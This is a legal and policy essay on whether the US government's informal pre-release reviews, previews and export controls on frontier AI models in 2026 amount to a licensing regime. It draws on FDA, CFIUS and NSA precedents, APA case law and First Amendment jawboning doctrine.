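GPT-5.6 came out before the August framework was ready, so its limited preview may have been a stopgap. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step. Later releases are a better guide to whether officials have made a habit of this, but there is little public evidence about them.

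Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes closest to the same pattern. Google announced it on October 28 and at first gave it only to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google planned to release it more widely after gathering feedback and improving the model's guardrails, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page on the software directory TrustList, reports that Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10. This was again thirteen days after the first limited access.

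The matching interval is probably a coincidence. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes Fairwind, which Google had set up by September 2, as a program for governments and trusted partners, so Google already had a way to release powerful cyber tools in stages. Google attributed the wait to its own work on guardrails. Carbon therefore shows the first mark and probably the second. There is no public evidence that the general release waited for the government's answer, or that officials helped choose the defenders who got it first.

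Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on November 9. Organizations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 must apply through the company's verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards, which the company considers strong enough for general release. Fable 5.2 set records at release, so Anthropic's June promise to give the government early access probably covered it. A government review before launch is therefore likely, but the public record doesn't show whether one took place, how long it lasted, or whether Anthropic would have delayed the release until a bad result changed.

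*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on September 3. A phased release proves little, since developers also stage releases when they are short of computing power. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on November 17 simultaneously in OpenAI's product for work, its coding tool and its interface for developers. Paying users had it that day, with no visible preview for approved partners.

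This is surprising if the government restricts models because of their cyber abilities. AISI, Britain's AI testing institute, has since put GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest cyber range, a simulated and well-defended corporate network that the model must break into by devising new attacks. Astra completed all 12 tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's control, failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Yet officials held back Sol in June, and Astra went straight to paying customers in November.

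There are at least three explanations. OpenAI may have taken GPT-6.2 Astra to the government early enough to finish the review before the launch date. Officials may have decided that its safeguards were good enough, regardless of what the model could do without them. Or the administration may have stopped asking for limited previews. A review under the framework could also leave no visible trace, because the government gets its 30 days of access before any outside partner gets the model. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear even which models the framework covers.

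A smooth release is thus weak evidence that the review is voluntary. Drivers must have licenses, yet most never have trouble over them because they renew on time. If a developer released a highly capable model without consulting anyone in government and officials did nothing, that would suggest the review is voluntary. No leading American developer is publicly known to have tried such a release since June.

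### Licensing or cooperation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may have it early, and when the public gets it. Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis, gives most weight to the order of events: the disclaimer of licensing, the export controls on Anthropic ten days later, and then OpenAI's limited preview. He sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer with a new frontier model.

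Conner objects that the president has taken control over models without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His argument is convincing for June and July but weaker as a description of a settled system. He treats the July green light as having formalized government approval for public releases, but a single clearance, which the White House denies, could not do that. The quick release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November also gives some reason to doubt that the system is settled.

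The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes formal pre-approval of AI, reaches a similar conclusion. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) compares the government's review of models with the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which Londoño considers deeply flawed. But a drug company at least knows that the agency must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give reasons, and allow an appeal. With Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Londoño writes, outsiders do not know what made the models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. He calls the result a licensing system in disguise and thinks it is worse than an open one.

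Londoño also infers from the Fable episode that companies which don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation, but the episode does not quite support this. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and by the administration's account it got into trouble for refusing a later request. This suggests that the government expects companies to obey its requests after testing as well as take part in the tests, which makes the arrangement look more like a license that officials can revoke.

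Roytburg and Nolan cite two other critics. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor regime built from existing legal powers.

The order explicitly disclaims a "mandatory" licensing requirement. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, pointed to that disclaimer in June when it read the order as continuing the administration's preference for voluntary work with industry over mandates. But the critics are describing a license that no law requires, so the disclaimer doesn't contradict them. It also doesn't settle how officials will treat a developer that turns them down.

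Altman's comments are better evidence. Smillie reported that on the day GPT-5.6 became generally available, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and said OpenAI had made "many changes" along the way, which he did not specify. He thought it was good for the government to test new models as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick. Officials and the company may well have wanted the same thing, and the government's experts may have found real problems that OpenAI was glad to fix.

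Altman also had reason to be polite about officials who would soon be looking at his next model. He said he expected things to go much more smoothly "our next time through," which assumes there would be a next time. And a friendly process can still be a licensing process, since drug companies also spend months in constructive discussions with the FDA. Whether a review works as a license depends on who decides when the discussion is over. The government decided for GPT-5.6, but the public evidence is too thin to tell who decided for the models released in the fall.

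### Why people comply with other voluntary reviews

Companies and researchers have submitted to voluntary government reviews for decades, and some of these reviews came to work much like licenses. They complied for quite different reasons.

Since 1992 the FDA has invited developers of genetically engineered plants to consult it before they sell food made from them. A developer that has added a gene to corn, for example, sends the agency a summary of what protein the gene produces, whether that protein could be toxic or cause allergies, and how the corn's nutrients compare with those of ordinary corn. FDA scientists ask questions until they are satisfied. The agency then sends a letter, which is not a formal approval, saying that it has no further questions and that the company remains responsible for the safety of its food.

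The FDA has completed well over a hundred of these consultations, and developers of engineered crops rarely sell one without consulting first. In 2001 the agency proposed requiring notice at least 120 days before marketing, but it never finalized the rule, and companies kept consulting voluntarily.

One reason is that the FDA has strong powers over food already on sale. If it decides that a new protein is an unapproved food additive, it can treat the food as adulterated and have it seized. Another reason is that customers, such as grain traders and food manufacturers, do not want a crop that might force a recall. They saw how expensive a recall could be in 2000, when StarLink corn, which the Environmental Protection Agency had cleared only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. A letter from the FDA reassures them, and often foreign buyers too.

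By the four marks, this consultation is close to a license. It causes much less alarm than the AI review because the FDA has published what it looks for, posts the outcomes, and has authority from Congress over the danger it asks about. Developers can read the FDA's criteria before they spend money on a crop. Frontier model developers have no access to the NSA's threshold, and no statute prohibits selling a model that is too good at hacking. Market pressure is also weaker for the AI review so far, since customers signed up for GPT-6.2 Astra without waiting for a government letter.

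**Foreign investment.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses endanger national security. Filing is voluntary for most deals. If the buyer and seller file, the committee has 45 days for a review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

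Companies file because the committee can examine an unfiled deal years after it closes, and the president can order the buyer to sell. In 2016 the Chinese company Beijing Kunlun bought a majority stake in the dating app Grindr without filing. The committee later became concerned about the purchase, and in 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell the app, which it did the next year. A cleared deal is normally safe from later review and a forced sale, unless the parties gave false information or broke the conditions they agreed to. Buyers of sensitive companies therefore often make clearance a condition of closing, accepting the wait in return for certainty.

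The review of frontier models has a similar threat behind it but offers no such protection. Fable 5 was tested before launch and still became subject to export controls, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 would prevent the same outcome for a developer that had given the NSA its full thirty days. The order also sets no deadline for an answer. Developers would have much more reason to volunteer if a completed review bound the government, as CFIUS clearance largely does.

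CFIUS also shows that voluntary filing can become mandatory. A 2018 law led to mandatory filing for some investments, including certain deals involving critical technologies. By then the committee had reviewed foreign investments for decades, so Congress could build on procedures that companies and their lawyers already knew.

**Cryptography research.** The closest precedent involves the NSA itself. In the 1970s academics began to publish strong encryption methods, ending the agency's near monopoly on the subject. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that publishing such work could violate arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby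 Ray Inman, argued publicly that the country might need legal controls on cryptography research.

A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in 1981. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold something, but they would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that researchers should not accept even voluntary restraint.

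Some authors took part because they accepted that a paper might reveal something dangerous, and because a voluntary scheme seemed better than the law Inman had suggested. Others ignored the scheme, usually without consequences. It had the first two marks, but the last two were weak, especially for academics with secure jobs. Companies had more to lose, and in 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer with no such ties, got hold of a copy and posted it on the internet, and the government did not prosecute him.

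The NSA returned to the subject in 2026. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found. They did not announce a pause, but said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

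So far the companies have done the part of the NSA's request that responsible researchers might do unasked. People who find a serious flaw in widely used software commonly withhold the details until others can repair it. The rest of the request would burden the companies more, because it would stop work they consider valuable and give the NSA a say in who does it. If they can keep declining that part without suffering consequences, complying was voluntary. OpenAI did not test whether it could refuse without consequences in the case of GPT-5.6.

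## When informal guidance binds, and when a court can review it

A developer that believed the government had no right to delay its model could sue, but it would need to show that officials had done something legally binding and that the law allows a judge to review it. Both are fairly easy to show when an agency publishes a regulation, but much harder when officials work through a classified benchmark, an unpublished framework and private conversations.

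### Rules, interpretations and statements of policy

The APA's notice-and-comment steps are meant for legislative rules, which create new duties and have the force of law. The act exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy, in which an agency tells the public how it plans to use its discretion.

Suppose a statute requires employers to provide "adequate lighting." If the agency in charge requires 300 lux at every workbench, it has made a legislative rule, and an employer with 250 lux has broken the law. If it announces that "lighting" includes emergency lights, it is interpreting the statute. If it announces that inspectors will visit warehouses first this year, it has made a statement of policy, which it can change the following week.

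Real documents are harder to classify, partly because most rules also interpret something, as Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* points out. Agencies also have a reason to leave the distinction unclear, since a contested rulemaking can take years while an official can issue guidance in days. Courts therefore look beyond the label an agency gives a document.

### How courts decide whether a document binds

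The D.C. Circuit's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) concerned corn contaminated with aflatoxin, a mold toxin that can cause cancer. The FDA had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion, above which it would treat corn as adulterated. Consumer groups thought this too lenient and complained that the agency had never asked for public comment. The FDA replied that the number only guided its own enforcement decisions.

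The D.C. Circuit considered whether the action level imposed obligations and whether it left FDA officials genuinely free to decide each case. The court gave some weight to the agency's own description of the policy but far more to the policy's wording, because the choice between "will" and "may" had been decisive in earlier cases. The FDA had written that it "will" regard food above the level as adulterated. It had also let producers apply for exceptions, which they would not need if the level did not bind them. The court held that the action levels were legislative rules and that the FDA should have taken public comment.

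Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point, preferring the court's 1974 test, which depended on a document's practical effect in later proceedings. He considered the FDA's action level a statement of policy because, in a lawsuit over a shipment of corn, the agency would still have had to prove that the corn was adulterated and could not simply cite the level. His test would make it almost impossible to challenge the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models on the ground that it is a rule, because no later proceeding exists in which anyone would apply it. The majority's approach leaves more room for a challenge, since a court could examine whether officials treat the threshold as fixed.

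The FDA responded to its defeat by announcing that its action levels bound nobody. Agencies now routinely attach such disclaimers, but the D.C. Circuit (2000) showed in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* that a disclaimer may not be enough. The case concerned air pollution permits, which states issue to power plants and factories under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the EPA rejected a state's permit program, the state could lose federal highway money and the EPA could take over its permits. In 1998 the EPA issued guidance telling states to check whether each plant monitored its emissions well enough and to demand more monitoring if it did not. The document ended with a statement that it was solely guidance and not final agency action.

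The judges dismissed that statement as boilerplate and set the guidance aside. They wrote that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" when, for example, an agency bases enforcement on it or leads companies and states to believe that the agency will reject permits that do not comply (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2000). The form of the document matters little. In a case about pesticide research, the D.C. Circuit (2003) struck down a policy that the EPA had announced in a press release.

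Later decisions have made such challenges harder to win. In 2014 the same court, in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, refused to review EPA guidance on permits for coal mines because mining companies could legally ignore it, even though they felt strong pressure to follow it. The D.C. Circuit (2019) dismissed a challenge to an EPA memo because nobody had to obey it, and called this area of law "byzantine." Judge Robert Wilkins (2020) called the question "seemingly labyrinthine" in another case the court dismissed. The decisions are hard to reconcile fully, but a challenger now needs more than evidence that companies feel they must comply.

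Frontier models raise a further problem that those EPA cases did not, because Congress has given no agency power over their release. When a court finds that guidance is really a rule, an agency with power over the subject can usually take public comments and issue the rule properly. Officials could not repair the August framework this way if a court found it binding. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system of government approval for models would require new legislation. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

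### Why companies follow guidance they could ignore

Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found many of them through earlier interviewees, so the study is better evidence of why companies follow guidance than of how often they do.

Companies told Parrillo that they follow guidance when they need an agency's approval for a product, because arguing over a nonbinding document delays the approval. They also follow it when the agency inspects them constantly under rules too complicated to obey perfectly, because officials are more forgiving of companies with a reputation for good faith. Some follow it because they fear that being accused of a violation would ruin them, even if they eventually won. A company's compliance staff also often want to follow the guidance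 for professional reasons.

Frontier developers face most of these pressures. They deal repeatedly with CAISI and with defense officials who may also be their customers. After June 12 they knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Many of their safety and security staff presumably want outside testing anyway. Developers need no legal approval to release a model, which should weaken the pressure, but a company waiting for the government's go-ahead may not feel that it does. In June, before the government had written the framework, the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* advised developers to start evaluating whether their models might be covered, because participation could become an industry norm.

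Parrillo mostly does not blame officials for this. They often hesitate to make exceptions because each one takes time to justify and competitors complain about unequal treatment. He recommends that agencies explain every exception and offer it to any company in the same position. This is good advice, but it works only if companies can see the guidance and the exceptions. Google cannot ask for the same treatment as OpenAI if neither company is allowed to know how officials reached their decision.

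Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, is more suspicious. In *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997), he describes agencies that threaten a sanction or withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" compliance with something they could not require directly. For example, the FDA had no general power to order drug recalls, but it could seize a company's products and warn the public about them, so companies recalled drugs when the FDA asked.

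Noah's description fits the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 quite well if officials made Anthropic's promise of early access a condition of lifting the export controls, but the public record does not show whether they did.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defends some threats of this kind. In *Agency Threats* (2011), he argues that an agency facing a new and fast-changing industry may do better to warn companies than to write a rule. It knows too little to write a good rule, and a bad one could last for decades. A warning is easy to issue and easy to withdraw.

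Frontier AI changes at least as fast as anything Wu had in mind. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had passed every hacking test that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that worried officials in June, had failed. A rule written for the June models would have been out of date before the agency finished reading the public comments. Mark and Scher, who favor formal approval of models, also worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

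But Wu's argument also requires that a company be able to ignore an agency's threat and challenge any resulting action in court. This has worked in telecommunications. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published four principles on open internet access as a statement of policy. Comcast later interfered with its customers' file sharing, and the commission issued an order against the company in 2008. Comcast sued, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the commission had not shown that it had the authority to do so. A frontier developer that ignored a request might instead receive an is-informed letter, which it could hardly challenge under the APA. Even where a court could step in, few companies will risk defying the agency, as Jerry Brito objected to Wu in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014).

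Wu also treats threats as a temporary measure, for use until the agency understands the industry well enough to write a rule or leave the industry alone. Executive Order 14409 does not provide for a later rule, and no agency could write one without new authority from Congress. Other developers also learn little from threats they cannot see. Wu's case for informal action is therefore strong for the first months after Mythos, when officials had little time and knew little about the new models, but it weakens the longer the arrangement continues.

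### The test for final agency action

A court normally reviews an agency's action under the APA only if the action is final. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so it cannot be tentative. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

In that case the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another federal agency to keep more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Ranchers who would lose irrigation water sued. The advice was formally only an opinion, but the other agency risked serious penalties if it ignored the advice, and following it gave legal protection. The Court held that the opinion was final.

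In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to a much less formal act, a social media post in which Secretary Hegseth announced a ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it literally. Lin rejected this argument because it would let an agency escape review by exceeding its powers. Hegseth was the head of the department, his words left no room for refusal, and the department could enforce them by quietly giving contracts to other companies.

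Lin also found that eight other agencies had issued final and unlawful orders to stop using Claude in response to President Trump's instruction. Five more, including the Commerce Department, had taken steps toward compliance, but the evidence did not show that they had completed a decision, so Anthropic lost its APA claims against them. Lin's reasoning does not bind courts in Washington, where a developer might well sue, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on exactly what an official wrote.

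**The August framework.** The White House called the framework final on August 3, so it probably meets the first part of the test. It probably fails the second part, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A challenger could cite *Appalachian Power* to argue that the framework binds in practice. As evidence, the challenger could quote Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, who said the bureau has "tools" for developers who bypass the process. But Kessler said this before officials had finished the framework, and one remark at a hearing is weak evidence of a policy. A developer would have a better case if the department had restricted several models whose developers did not take part in the process.

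The NSA's decision that a particular model is covered has no legal consequences for the developer, because no public rule requires the Commerce Department to restrict a covered model or leave an uncovered one alone. That distinguishes the decision from the advice in *Bennett*, which it might otherwise resemble more closely because it concerns one product and other agencies can act on it. Even if the framework were a legislative rule, the government could argue that it did not have to take comments because of the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

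The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the government worked on its testing framework, which makes the request look temporary. The clearance in July was more like a finished decision, but OpenAI had no reason to challenge a decision in its favor. The larger obstacle to review is the second part of the test. Hegseth gave contractors an order, but there is no public evidence that anyone ordered OpenAI to wait or told it what would happen if it did not. A court would probably find that the government only made a request.

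The government can impose a de facto licensing requirement without taking final agency action, because an action is final under *Bennett* only if it has legal consequences, and practical consequences for a company that refuses are not enough. Even if OpenAI is right that it had no real choice, it may have nothing to challenge under the APA.

### When the request comes from the White House

Another problem with the GPT-5.6 request is that it came from two White House offices. The APA applies only to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the Commerce Department counted Americans serving overseas in the 1990 census. The department's figures were not final, because the president could change them before sending them to Congress, and the president's own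 action was outside the APA.

*Franklin* could matter if officials test a model and the president then decides personally whether to ask the developer to wait. The test results would be only advice, and a court could not review the president's decision under the APA. The court could still stop other officials from carrying out an illegal order, as the Supreme Court did in the steel case. Lin likewise granted relief against the agencies and not against Trump. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to give the instruction, because the company had barely argued it.

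The D.C. Circuit treats a White House office as an agency if it has substantial authority of its own, but not if it only advises and assists the president. In 1971 the court held that the Office of Science and Technology was an agency because it evaluated federal research programs as well as advising the president. That office preceded the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that approached OpenAI. In 1996 the court held that the National Security Council was not an agency.

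It is less clear whether ONCD, the other office, counts as an agency under the APA. Congress created it in a law that took effect in 2021, and the Senate confirms its director. It reviews other agencies' cybersecurity budgets and coordinates their work, which suggests some independent authority. But its director is mainly the president's adviser on cybersecurity, and the courts have not settled the question. If ONCD is not an agency, the APA does not apply to its requests. That could give the White House a reason to make sensitive requests through ONCD instead of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and clearly covered.

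### The export-control exemption

Lutnick's letter of June 12 easily passes the *Bennett* test. A cabinet secretary sent it, it took effect at once, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. Of the government's three actions, this one seems the most appropriate for a court to review.

Congress has largely prevented that. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, functions that officials exercise under the 2018 export-control act are not subject to the APA's provisions on rulemaking, licensing or judicial review. The Commerce Department therefore did not need to take comments before sending the letter. Anthropic also could not use the APA to argue that the letter was arbitrary or that officials had hidden their real reasons, although both arguments helped it win against the Pentagon before Lin. The exemption does not cover proceedings to impose civil penalties, but a developer would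 have to violate the order to get such a proceeding, and willful violations are crimes.

A few claims survive, and Judge Patricia Millett (2022) explained the main one in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. The department had accused FedEx of 53 violations for shipping aircraft parts and equipment to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. The department said FedEx should have known that its screening software caught a buyer only if the name exactly matched the government's list. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued over the department's position that a shipper can be liable for unknowingly helping with an illegal export.

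Because of the exemption, FedEx could not sue under the APA. It argued instead that the department had acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. Courts heard such claims long before the APA existed. To bring one, a plaintiff must show three things:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
- No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory.

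FedEx met the first two conditions but lost on the third. Millett wrote that "garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough" and compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of a football game. The Supreme Court adopted the comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

This standard changes which objections to the June 12 letter are worth making. The most discussed objection, that an answer from Fable 5 is not an export, may well be correct. But it depends on how to read "release" and "technology," and a court could call a mistake about those words only an ordinary legal error. The procedural objection may have a better chance. If the department skipped a step that the 2018 act clearly requires before it can control an emerging technology, a court could find that it violated a specific command. The government would reply that the act allows interim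 controls, such as telling a company that it needs an export license, so this objection is also far from certain.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The decision seems to give developers only limited help in challenging the export-control bureau. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) warns that it makes the bureau more vulnerable because the bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security." But the Court based its decision on the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply to export controls. In the FedEx case, Millett also relied on deference to the executive branch in matters of national security.

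Courts can also still hear constitutional claims, because they do not assume that Congress meant to block such claims unless it said so very clearly. The trial judge in the FedEx case considered the company's due process claim before rejecting it. A developer or customer could also argue that an order restricting an AI model violates the First Amendment.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion Legaltech, did. The San Jose, California, company sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its platform relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion asked the court to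 set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* on June 23 in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company claimed violations of the export-control act, the sanctions statute and the APA. The exemption would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could have argued that the exemption did not apply because access to a model is not an export, so the department was not using its export powers. But accepting that argument would let a plaintiff avoid the exemption by claiming that the department had misread the act, and Millett refused to let FedEx bring a disguised APA claim.

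According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the letter, Legion also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects. The weakness in this argument was that Lutnick had relied on the export-control act, which has no such protection. Legion's strongest remaining argument was probably that the department had plainly exceeded its authority under that act.

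Before a court could consider any of this, Legion had to establish standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling in its favor would probably fix. Customers often have difficulty showing causation because the company that stopped serving them may have had its own reasons. In its complaint, which TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes, Legion alleged that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement. Legion also alleged that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

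Legion's Canadian developers lost access because the letter required it, so Legion had a good argument for standing. If Legion had employed only Americans, the government could have blamed Legion's injury on Anthropic's inability to check users' nationality.

Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have had a much weaker case. OpenAI had its own safety reasons for releasing the model in stages, the general public waited thirteen days, and the government had not publicly ordered anything. Even if a judge had told officials to withdraw their request, OpenAI could still have withheld the model.

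The department lifted the controls on June 30, one week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before the court reached these questions. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, published on July 31, describes the suit as dismissed. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process." No judge ruled on that, so the dismissal is not a precedent for either side.

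Legion might have tried to continue its case. A case normally becomes moot when the plaintiff gets what it wanted, but courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. The controls had ended quickly, after eighteen days. Courts are also wary of finding a case moot when the government stops its conduct voluntarily and could resume it. Lin let the Pentagon case continue partly because officials still defended what they had done, and the Commerce Department never conceded that its letter was unlawful. But Legion would have had to show that it was likely to lose access again, and it would still have faced the standard under which FedEx lost. Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay for more litigation.

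### Why a company that agrees rarely sues

The developer usually has the best claim, because officials deal with it directly. But agreeing to a request weakens that claim, because the government can argue that the developer chose to wait and was not forced to. If the developer also signs an agreement, it may give up its right to sue. FedEx waived judicial review of both its settlements with the Commerce Department and could later challenge only the general policy behind them.

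Developers also have reason to agree because negotiating can be faster than suing. Anthropic got both models back after eighteen days of negotiation. In the Pentagon case, Lin temporarily blocked the designation within weeks, but she did not issue her final ruling until late August, and the related case in Washington was still pending in December. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, so a full lawsuit over a model could easily outlast its time at the frontier.

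Anthropic sued the Pentagon after refusing Hegseth's terms and receiving a designation that threatened billions of dollars in revenue. It responded differently to the June 12 letter, criticizing the decision but complying. The Next Web reported that when reporters asked about Legion's suit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership." At the time, Anthropic was still negotiating with the department that could let it switch its models back on.

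Others can sometimes sue when the regulated company will not. Consumer groups brought *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* because corn growers had no reason to complain about a lenient limit. The FDA had published its action level, so the groups knew what to challenge. A business waiting for a frontier model may not know that officials have asked the developer to delay it, and without access to their conversations, it would struggle to prove that the request caused the delay.

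## Where government persuasion becomes unlawful coercion

A developer that has nothing to challenge under the APA may still have a claim under the First Amendment. That claim does not require final agency action, and it can be brought against White House offices such as ONCD as well as agencies, because the Constitution binds every federal official. Jawboning is the usual name for informal government pressure on a private party to do what the government has not ordered and may be unable to order. Officials may ask, argue and criticize as forcefully as they like, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. A developer would have to show that officials threatened it and that they did so to suppress speech, a purpose that is much harder to show for an AI model than for a book.

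### From paperbacks to social media

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members voted on which paperbacks and magazines were "objectionable" for readers under 18 and wrote to the distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for four New York publishers in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. The commission typically asked for the firm's cooperation, mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and said the police had the list too. An officer usually came by soon afterward to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, which included the novel *Peyton Place*, and collected unsold copies from the shops.

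The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, and Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. The Court still held that the firm's compliance was not voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. Justice William Brennan objected especially to the commission's avoidance of legal safeguards. In a prosecution, the state would have had to prove in court that a book was obscene. The commission gave publishers no hearing and no explanation beyond the word "objectionable," and no judge reviewed its lists. The notices also kept the books from adults, who had a right to buy them.

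Brennan still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately before going to court if they genuinely wanted to help it obey a valid law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, thought the commission only needed to moderate its language, since a distributor with competent lawyers could ignore the notices and defend itself if the state prosecuted.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to pressure on a speaker's business partners. According to the NRA's complaint, as the Court recounted it, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London shortly after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She told them her department would be less interested in technical violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.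 Lloyd's agreed, and Vullo then wrote to insurers and banks, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly describe conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, and Vullo could pursue those violations, but she could not use them to punish the group's advocacy.

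The decision was a limited victory for the NRA because the Court assumed that the allegations were true and did not decide whether Vullo was immune from the suit. The encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the Second Circuit dismissed the case in 2025, after finding that earlier cases had not clearly established that conduct like Vullo's was unlawful.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because the government enforces most laws by threatening penalties. A court must also ask how the coercion harmed someone's speech. Pressure on a bookseller obviously harms speech, but Jackson thought the link was less clear for pressure on an insurer, and suggested that courts treat such cases as retaliation. The plaintiff would then have to show that the official acted because of the plaintiff's speech.

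Less than a month after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for people to sue over government pressure on someone else in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Federal officials had repeatedly urged social media companies to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued, saying the companies had restricted their posts under government pressure. An appeals court agreed that some officials had gone beyond lawful persuasion and limited what those officials could say to the companies.

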